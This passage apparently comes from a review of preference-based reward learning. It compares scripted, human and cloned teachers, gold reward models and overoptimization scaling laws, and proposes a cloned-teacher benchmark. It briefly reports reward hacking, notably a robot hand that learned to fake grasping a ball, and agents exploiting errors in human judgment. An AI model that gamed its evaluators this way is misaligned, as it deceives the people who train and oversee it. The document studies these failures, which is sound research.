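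In the racing game Enduro, a script can miss progress that hasn't yet earned points. An agent that explores at random rarely passes another car, so many early clips earn no points, and the script scores any two of these clips as a tie. The contractors tended to favor any progress toward passing a car. The agent trained on their answers outscored one trained with a standard algorithm on the game's real score.

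These comparisons are rough. Each human result comes from a single run, while the scripted results are averages of three or five. For two of the robotics tasks, one of the researchers answered the questions. The researchers also removed penalties for large torques from the robotics rewards, because a viewer cannot see torque. A benchmark that keeps such penalties gives the scripted teacher information that no human teacher would have.

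### The same learners with both teachers

A larger comparison suggests that the choice of teacher can change which algorithm looks best. For *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) hired about 100 people with no background in robotics or reinforcement learning. They trained separate reward models on the crowd's answers and on scripted answers, then used each to train agents with three algorithms (IQL, TD3BC and CQL) that learn from fixed recordings of behavior. The table shows average scores on nine datasets of simulated robots walking, hopping or running, where 100 is expert performance.

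| Reward model | Teacher | IQL | TD3BC | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network | Script | 73.7 | 74.8 | 50.9 |
| Simple network | Crowd | 73.3 | 51.9 | 50.1 |
| Transformer | Script | 69.9 | 63.3 | 52.1 |
| Transformer | Crowd | 69.1 | 71.8 | 55.7 |

With the simple network, TD3BC scored highest with the scripted teacher but fell far behind IQL with the crowd. With the transformer, IQL scored highest with the scripted teacher and TD3BC scored highest with the crowd. A laboratory that chose by scripted results would have picked the wrong algorithm both times and lost 21 points with the simple network and 3 with the transformer. Each score averages only three runs, so luck may explain the smaller reversal.

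In some tasks with more complicated goals, agents trained on the crowd's answers did better than agents trained on the script's. In three driving scenarios, where the task's own reward combined eight factors, they succeeded 71% of the time on average, compared with 63% for the script-trained agents. The researchers found that the agents trained on human answers drove more cautiously and followed the rules more closely.

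However, Yuan and colleagues gave these teachers written criteria and five worked examples, and discarded work that disagreed too often with experts' answers. In one driving task, these steps raised agreement with the experts to 98%. Ordinary users would receive no such training, so their answers would probably be less consistent.

More recent studies found smaller differences, though they tested fewer people. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared scripted and human teachers using a method that needs only ten answered questions per task and extends those answers to thousands of other pairs of clips by comparing the videos. Four people without a robotics background answered questions for four robot-arm tasks, and the researchers reused existing human answers for three walking and hopping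 datasets. The average score was 78.6 with the script and 75.5 with people.

Most of that gap comes from one dataset, in which a two-legged robot scored 108.1 with the script and 90.8 with people. Without that dataset, the averages are 73.7 with the script and 72.9 with people. An agent that receives zero reward for everything scores 100.7 on the walking dataset, because the recordings already contain good walking, so the robot did worse with human answers than with none. In the arm tasks, people and the script probably agreed on most questions, since it is easy to see whether a drawer is open. Luu and colleagues report this comparison only for their own method, so it doesn't show whether several methods would rank in the same order with people as with the script.

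In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) compared two methods using both scripted and human teachers. Teachers rated one clip at a time instead of choosing between two. Eight people took part. Seven rated clips of a reaching arm and six rated clips of a hopping robot, each giving 100 ratings per task. Their new method beat an older one with both simulated ratings (p < .03) and human ratings (p < .006), and did only slightly worse with human ratings than with simulated ones.

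This is encouraging, but with only two methods, guessing would pick the right winner half the time. The script's ratings and people's ratings were much less alike. The script sorted clips into classes by their true return, and the researchers drew the same number of clips from each class. People used between 4 and 12 classes, sometimes put a single clip in a class, and often gave different ratings to clips with similar returns.

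Cao and colleagues also tested their method with people. Five volunteers answered 400 questions in total to teach a simulated arm to open a window. The researchers asked them to avoid ties and showed each clip's cumulative reward above the animation. They intended the number only as a loose guide, but a volunteer who always picked the clip with the larger number would have answered exactly as a perfect script does. The new method again beat the older one, but this is little evidence of how it would do with people who judge from the clips alone.

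Most of these studies are also biased toward scripted teachers, because they grade every agent by the task's original reward or score. If people prefer a slower but steadier walk and the robot learns it, the robot scores lower. Human answers can therefore look worse than scripted ones even when the robot has learned exactly what people wanted.

User studies are still uncommon. Kharyal and colleagues cite a review of work from 2012 to 2024, which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the proposed algorithms with anyone but themselves.

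### Total reward or quality of decisions

B-Pref's teacher may also judge clips by a different standard than people do. Its formula adds up the reward in a clip, but people may instead consider regret, which is how far the behavior falls short of the best possible. Suppose a car earns more reward the closer it is to its destination. In one clip it starts nearby and drives away, and in another it starts far off and drives straight there. The first clip can have the higher total, but many people would prefer the second because the driver made better decisions.

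*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes an experiment that trained people to judge clips by either regret or total reward before they compared 50 pairs. When the learner also assumed regret, answers from people trained on regret produced near-optimal behavior more often than answers from a control group. Training people on total reward, with a learner that assumed the same rule, gave comparatively poor results. That could mean the rule is hard to follow or that answers based on it are less informative. In both cases, a benchmark that varies only the size of a scripted teacher's errors would miss a fault in the teacher's rule.

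### Errors that depend on the question

B-Pref's mistaken teacher is equally likely to err on every question. Its random teacher errs more often when two clips have similar true rewards, but not when they look alike and have very different rewards. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) gives the example of a soccer ball that is barely visible, so a viewer may overlook the detail that matters.

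One study scripted teachers to make mistakes on particular questions, such as pairs of similar clips or pairs that the learner's current reward function rates almost equally. It tested an algorithm designed to filter out random mistakes. When 10% of the answers were wrong, the agent scored lower with these targeted mistakes than with random ones in 20 of 24 combinations of task and type of mistake. Many of the gaps were small compared with the variation between runs.

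At higher error rates, it mattered more which answers were wrong. When 30% of the answers were wrong, a simulated cheetah scored 473 with random mistakes but only 182 when the mistakes fell on pairs the learner rated almost equally. A two-legged walker showed the opposite pattern, scoring 363 with random mistakes and 498 with mistakes on near-equal pairs. The error rate alone is therefore a poor predictor of how much the errors will hurt performance.

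The same study found an even larger difference with a small vision-language model as the teacher. In a pole-balancing task, the model answered 45.8% of questions wrong, which is close to guessing. The agent still reached an average return of −201, compared with −2,237 when mistakes were random but equally common (higher is better). Most of the model's mistakes were on nearly identical images, where a wrong answer does little harm.

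The type of mistake also affects which algorithm performs best. On the cheetah task, the algorithm built to filter random mistakes was not the best of four algorithms in 94% of the cases tested. A laboratory whose human teachers err in other ways could choose that algorithm because of a benchmark with only random mistakes. But Li and colleagues based their scripted teachers on ideas about how people err, and leave studies with people to future work.

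### Differences between people and changes over time

A single reward function also cannot represent teachers who want different things. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) includes such disagreement in its test by giving each simulated user separate weights for three features of the robot's behavior. It then adds errors like those in B-Pref, altering 16% or 28% of the answers. As with generated partners in Overcooked, though, someone has to choose the features and decide how common each preference is.

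People may also change their standards as the agent improves. A robot that takes a few steps without falling might get a high rating early in training and a low one later. Kharyal and colleagues allow for this in their learner, which starts with fine distinctions among poor clips and later groups those clips into one class. Their simulated ratings still come from the task's reward, so they cannot show how quickly real people's standards shift.

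The questions also change during training, because many learners ask about the pairs they are least sure of. Lee and colleagues found that, with the four-legged robot, this worked better than asking about random pairs. The teacher they programmed to make mistakes is as reliable on those pairs as on any others. If people find the same pairs confusing, a test with that teacher will overstate the benefit of asking about them. Only recorded human answers can show how often this happens, and researchers could also use them to train a cloned teacher.

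## Teachers cloned from human feedback

A cloned teacher would make the answers in a reward-learning benchmark more realistic but the results harder to score. In Overcooked, the game counts soups no matter who is playing, so a tester who replaces a person with a clone still knows the score. A cloned teacher supplies only answers, and people who want different things can give the same answers. Suppose people who watch clips of a walking robot nearly always pick the one where it stands more upright. They may care about posture, or they may want speed and assume that an upright robot is faster. A slow, upright robot would succeed only if they cared about posture, but a clone would answer identically in both cases, so the tester couldn't tell from its answers whether the robot had succeeded.

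*Preference Transformer* (2023) compared people with a scripted teacher on a task where a four-legged robot navigates a maze. People noticed whether the robot was heading in the right direction, which the script missed. The paper concludes that tests with scripted teachers can mislead and calls for a new benchmark. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) reports that one existing method did much worse with a scripted teacher than with people. A clone could give more realistic answers by reproducing human judgments, such as whether the robot is heading the right way, without anyone having to write rules for them.

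### Scoring the learner

The most direct solution is to tell people what to teach. In *S-EPOA* (2024), people read that a simulated cheetah should run as fast as possible, then judged clips of it. Researchers can measure the cheetah's speed, so they can tell how well a learner picks up the assigned goal from those judgments.

A known score also helps researchers detect faults in the teaching. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) found that human feedback worked clearly worse than scripted feedback in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. It attributes this largely to people who tried to steer the agent by favoring behavior they thought would help it, which distorted the learned reward. Without the games' scores, the researchers could hardly have distinguished this from a weak learning algorithm. The drawback of assigning a goal is that it tests how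 well people convey somebody else's wishes, and it excludes goals that nobody can write as a formula, such as driving politely.

Researchers can instead hold back some human answers and check how often the learned reward function predicts them. This doesn't require knowing the goal, but disagreement among people limits the possible score. If each person independently gives the majority's answer 90% of the time, two people agree on only 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions, and a reward function that always gives the majority's answer matches a new person 90% of the time. A score of 88% would be close to the highest possible. The check covers only clips that people have seen, and an agent that trains on the reward function may discover behavior unlike anything in those clips.

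People can also watch the trained agent and judge the result. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task with no built-in score, so someone had to judge it by watching. But later judges can share the teachers' blind spots. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without actually grasping it. A clone of those teachers would approve of the trick, and so might new judges watching from the same camera. The judges need a better view or more time than the teachers had.

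The assigned goal is the best basis for a benchmark's main score, because it can be used to grade finished behavior in thousands of runs without relying on the clone's evaluations. Held-out answers are useful for checking the reward function, and human judges can examine the few agents that do best.

### Simulators of real-time feedback

The closest thing to a cloned teacher for a game-playing agent comes from Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *GUIDE*. They had 50 people watch an agent learn and rate it continuously by moving a mouse pointer over a scale. A network learned to predict the rating f from the situation s and the agent's action a:

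Ĥ(s, a) ≈ f

After 10 minutes the person stopped, and the network supplied ratings for another 10 minutes. To correct for reaction time, the researchers matched each rating with what the agent had done two seconds earlier in a bowling game and one second earlier in two maze games. In the maze games, the agents' success rate was up to 30% higher than with the same algorithm without human feedback.

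These games have known goals, so the researchers could score the agents by how often they found a treasure or caught an opponent. The results are weaker evidence about the simulator. Zhang and colleagues held out one recording in five to decide when to stop training the simulator, but otherwise judged its predictions by eye. The agent also kept receiving the game's own reward after the person left, so its later progress doesn't show how much the simulated ratings contributed. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), a successor that converts the ratings into preferences, similarly uses a learned reward model once people have left.

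The simulator here was meant to save one person some work, so it needed to resemble only that person. A benchmark's teacher would have to represent people whose answers it never saw.

### Gold reward models

Language model researchers already use cloned teachers on a large scale and call them "gold" reward models. Gao and colleagues wanted to measure over-optimization, which happens when further training on an imperfect reward function makes an agent's behavior worse by the true standard. Measuring this with people would have required far too many answers, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, trained on human comparisons, to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels and kept the rest for testing.

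They then optimized a language model's responses for the small models' scores and tracked the gold score. It rose at first and then fell, while the small models' scores kept climbing. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimized language model and the original, a measure of how far the responses have moved. When the program generated n responses and kept the one the small model scored highest, the gold score followed

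R(d) = d(α − βd)

With reinforcement learning, the gold score followed R(d) = d(α − β log d). The constants α and β depend on the size of the small model and the amount of data. In the formula for picking the best of n responses, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and has lost all its gains at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula from results with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted results with n up to 60,000.

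Nobody could have drawn these curves with live labelers, which makes the study a good argument for cloned teachers. But Gao and colleagues name two important limits. Their setup leaves out any difference between people's labels and what people want. It also may not match real training, because the gold and small models are correlated. Both came from the GPT-3 family and could share a mistake, such as favoring long responses, in which case the gold score would not show the damage. The gold model was also more consistent than a person, because it always chose the response it scored higher.

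Later studies use larger teachers. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, had a 70-billion-parameter model label data for reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Their formula, which also covers the amount of preference data, explains 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. It describes learning from this teacher very well, but learning from people might follow a different curve.

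*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) gives an unusually open warning that part of the advantage it measured for the models under test may reflect agreement with its gold model and not with people. The gold model learned from votes on human stories posted on Reddit, and those models came from the same family as it. The paper proposes comparing the gold model with its version from before training on the votes, to see whether the two agree more as responses become less like the human stories. If they do, the gold model is relying on the preferences it had before that training.

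The risk is greater when the same model both answers the questions and grades the result. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) used a simulator built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback. It gives each of two responses a reward, then chooses between them with the same formula as B-Pref's teacher, with β = 1. With this teacher, a learner that chose its own questions needed fewer than 20,000 answers to match one trained on 200,000 answers about randomly sampled responses. The researchers project that the advantage would grow from tenfold to a thousandfold at a million answers. They also used the simulator to measure how often each trained model beat the original on 1,000 new prompts, and they report no test with people.

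Asghari and colleagues argue that their results are likely to carry over to people because the simulator is much larger than the 9-billion-parameter learner, which makes its choices too complex for the learner to copy easily. This rules out easy copying as a way to succeed, but it doesn't show that the simulator's choices are complex in the same way as people's, and the learner is still scored as correct when it copies the simulator's mistakes. The tenfold gain is large enough that some of it would probably remain if people replaced the simulator, but the projected thousandfold gain depends on an extrapolated curve and an untested simulator.

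*Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024), a study of which pairs are most worth labeling, also uses one gold model as both teacher and grader, and acknowledges that the model is not the real ground truth. It sensibly justifies using a model on the grounds that standards may change between batches if different people label them. A benchmark with an assigned goal could keep a consistent teacher and still grade the learner independently.

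### Cloned pilots

Clones can be compared directly with people in shared control, where a person flies or drives while a program, the copilot, corrects their commands. These clones steer instead of answering questions. Schaff and Walter (2020), in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*, recorded nine people landing a simulated spacecraft and cloned each of them. They trained one copilot with these clones and another with a "noisy" pilot, a skilled program that acts at random half the time. The table shows how two kinds of simulated pilot performed across 1,000 flights.

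| Simulated pilot | Result | No copilot | Copilot trained with noisy pilot | Copilot trained with clones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | Landed on target | 0.3% | 14.7% | 0.3% |
| Clone | Crashed | 99.6% | 48.1% | 1.5% |
| Noisy pilot | Landed on target | 19.9% | 86.6% | 60.2% |
| Noisy pilot | Crashed | 79.4% | 3.6% | 16.1% |

When 16 people flew with the copilot trained with clones, they landed successfully 90% of the time on average, and each did significantly better than without it. Judged by the clones' landings, this copilot was useless, because the clones were so poor at the task that it could keep them from crashing but could not get them to the target. Even the other copilot got them there on only about one flight in seven. The clones' crash rate was more informative, because people also crashed less with this copilot. A clone that is adequate for one measurement can therefore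 be worthless for another in the same experiment.

The noisy pilot, which contained no human data, came closer to the human success rate. The researchers tested people only with the copilot trained with clones, so nobody knows whether people would have done even better with the other copilot. Schaff and Walter still found the clones valuable for training, and *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026) continues the approach. It builds a simulated operator that acts as real operators did in the most similar recorded situations, and uses it to train a copilot for robot control.

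A cloned teacher should fail less severely than a cloned pilot. A pilot's mistake leaves the craft in a worse position for the next decision, but a teacher can answer one question badly and the next one well. The teacher's mistakes still affect later questions indirectly, through what the learner does with the answers.

### Questions close to a tie

Reward learners often ask about pairs of clips that are close to a tie, and recorded human answers are scarcest and least reliable on these pairs. S-EPOA found that people's choices matched the true reward less often as the difference between clips shrank, and notes that the problem is especially severe for learners that seek informative questions.

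*CLARIFY* (2025) measured the effect with people who taught a simulated walker, giving 100 answers in each of three runs. One learner selected the pairs on which its reward models disagreed most. People were willing to answer 53% of its questions, and 67% of their answers were correct. A second learner avoided pairs that looked ambiguous. People answered 63% of its questions and got 87% of those right, and the resulting walker scored 421, compared with 266 for the first learner. The gap in accuracy is wide, though it comes from only three runs.

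Suppose a clone gives the same answer as a person on 90% of random pairs but on only 55% of near-ties. A learner that asks 100 random questions gets about 10 answers that differ from the person's. If 80 of its questions are near-ties and the other 20 are random, it gets about 80 × 0.45 + 20 × 0.10 = 38, which a reader could not predict from the published accuracy of 90%.

Those answers also carry very little information. If both answers are equally likely beforehand and the clone matches the person with probability p, one answer from the clone gives

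I(p) = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information about the person's answer. This is 0.53 bits at 90% and 0.007 bits at 55%, so one answer about a random pair is worth more than 70 answers about near-ties. With this clone, a learner that seeks near-ties would look very inefficient.

Whether that is realistic depends on why the clone does badly. People may be guessing on near-ties, in which case the learner would do badly with them too, or they may see a real difference that the clone had too few examples to learn. Researchers can check by asking several people to judge the same near-ties. If two people agree only about half the time, there is little to learn. If they agree 80% of the time, the clone is missing a real difference, and the benchmark would score the learner too low.

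A clone can also err in the other direction, always giving the same answer where people would be split, which makes near-ties look more useful than they are. Some learners avoid this problem. Asghari and colleagues' learner used 100 small networks to predict each choice and asked about the pair on which the networks' predictions varied most. For a question about whether a comment was positive or negative, it selected the pair "positive" and "Neutral" over two responses that both amounted to "positive".

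### Behavior the labelers never saw

As it trains, a successful learner eventually behaves in ways that don't appear in the recorded clips. A clone trained on clips of robots that stumble and fall might have to compare two robots that have learned to slide along on their knees. It will give an answer, but the answer will depend on how the network happens to generalize.

This problem affects gold reward models at the far end of Gao and colleagues' curves, where the response picked as the best of 60,000 may be unlike anything the labelers compared. The fall in the gold score is probably real, since it fits what researchers have seen with human feedback, but its exact size depends on how the gold model scores unusual text.

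*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) tested reward models on six datasets of human preferences and found that they closely matched human answers on the pairs where they were most certain. This supports relying on a clone when it is confident about the kind of case people have already judged. The result doesn't extend to responses that a learner has optimized to get a high score, where a model can be both certain and wrong.

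Real teachers have exploitable weaknesses too. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists the concern that agents may learn to exploit errors in human judgment. A realistic clone should reproduce those errors, but it will also make errors of its own. If a benchmark uses the clone for grading, its scores cannot show which kind of error a learner has exploited.

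### Feedback that depends on the learner

People also judge the same action differently depending on what the learner did before. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, showed this with a virtual dog. Participants had to train it to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. After each step, they rated the dog from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats).

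The researchers had programmed the dog's behavior in advance. In the first two rounds, it was either "bad" and ran through the green squares, "alright" and took a safe detour, or "good" and took the best route. In the third round, it always took the detour. The average rating for the first step of that round was 9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. Participants rewarded the step when it improved on the dog's earlier behavior and punished it when it was the same or worse. Participants had also been told how well trained their dog was, which may have strengthened the effect.

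If a clone received only the dog's position and step, and were trained on equal numbers of people from the three groups, its best prediction would be the average, about −6.4. It would mildly punish the step for every dog, including those that people had rewarded. GUIDE's simulator has this limitation because it receives only the current situation and action.

MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that feedback resembles the advantage function,

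A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the total future reward the learner can expect after taking action a, and V(s) is what it can expect from its usual behavior. If an action is worth 6 and the learner usually gets 4, the feedback is +2. Once the learner has improved enough to expect 9, the same action gets −3. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extends this approach to neural networks and likewise treats feedback as the trainer's judgment of how recent behavior compares with what they want.

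A clone can capture the effect only if researchers recorded the learner's earlier behavior and gave it to the clone. Choices between two clips are probably less affected than ratings, because people compare the clips with each other. But a teacher who has watched a robot improve may still start to care about details that seemed unimportant when it could barely stand.

### Building a cloned-teacher benchmark

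A benchmark that addresses these problems would start with tasks that have a measurable goal, and people would teach that goal. It should record each answer with the full clips, the learner's stage of training, its recent behavior and the time the person took. Recording skips is as important as recording choices, since a clone trained without skips will answer every question. Some questions should come from random pairs of clips, some from several learners that choose their own questions, and some from agents late in training.

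Collecting the human answers takes a moderate amount of time. Participants in *DAPPER* (2025), a study of robot walking, took about seven seconds per answer. At that rate, 100 people who answered 200 questions each would need about 23 minutes apiece, or 39 hours in total, and other laboratories could reuse the 20,000 answers. The number of answers needed depends on the task. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance, even though their teacher's answers never contradicted one another.

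Researchers should then divide the data by person. If one person's answers appear in both the training and the test data, a clone can learn that person's habits and seem more accurate than it would be with a stranger. Differences between people can be large, and *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) finds that sources of human preference data vary widely in quality. When several people have answered the same question, the test should also include clips that no clone has seen, because a clone could otherwise score well by remembering the majority's answer.

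An evaluation needs several clones, trained on data from different groups of people and built with different kinds of network, to show whether a learner's rank depends on one clone's quirks. Researchers could release some of the clones for development and keep the rest hidden, as the Hanabi challenge does with its proxies.

Each clone also needs a calibration check. When it gives a clip a 70% probability, people should choose that clip about 70% of the time. An overall average can hide serious errors. Suppose a clone is perfectly calibrated on 900 ordinary questions, but on 100 near-ties it gives 80% to clips that people choose 55% of the time. Its average error is only 0.1 × 25 = 2.5 percentage points, but for a learner that asks about near-ties 80% of the time, the average error is 20 points. The check should therefore measure calibration separately on near-ties, questions that learners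 chose, and late-stage behavior.

Finally, people should teach the leading methods, with the same goal and number of questions as the clones had. They should also teach one or two methods that did badly with the clones, in case one of them works well with people.

### Scripted and cloned teachers together

A scripted teacher would still be useful in such a benchmark, because it can isolate the reason for a result. Researchers could test each method with a perfect script, with a script that makes random errors as often as the clone does, and with the clone. If S is the learner's score on the assigned task, the loss from realistic answers splits into two parts:

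S(perfect) − S(clone) = [S(perfect) − S(random errors)] + [S(random errors) − S(clone)]

If a method scores 90 with the perfect script, 80 with random errors and 55 with the clone, wrong answers in general lower its score by 10 points, and the particular pattern of the clone's answers lowers it by another 25. A benchmark that tests only random errors, such as those of the mistaken teacher in B-Pref, would not measure the 25-point drop.

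Human answers can also improve the script. DAPPER had five people compare 105 pairs of clips of a four-legged robot with a reference video. On the most similar pairs, people chose "can't decide" about 60% of the time, while everyone could decide once the difference exceeded 0.4 on the study's scale. DAPPER then used a script that skipped pairs with differences below thresholds of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 in experiments with up to 2,000 questions per run. The script has a known goal and skips questions roughly where people do, but it is always right when it answers, whereas people sometimes picked the wrong clip on close pairs.

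In CLARIFY's tests on the walking task, a script that skipped close pairs could answer only 16% of the questions from the learner that looked for disagreement. People answered 53% of that learner's questions but got a third of those answers wrong. The two experiments had different settings, but they suggest that a script can harmlessly skip questions that people would answer incorrectly. A clone trained on both answers and skips would be more likely to reproduce the mistakes.

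Some tasks don't need a clone. *MENTOR* (2024) found that human and scripted labels differed in 10% to 20% of cases, yet agents learned about equally fast from both in a block-pushing task and a four-room maze. A laboratory could start with a few hundred human answers and check whether the errors cluster in certain kinds of questions. If the errors look random, a script with the same error rate may be enough. If they cluster, the laboratory can program the same pattern into the script and check whether the learner's score drops as much as it does with a clone.
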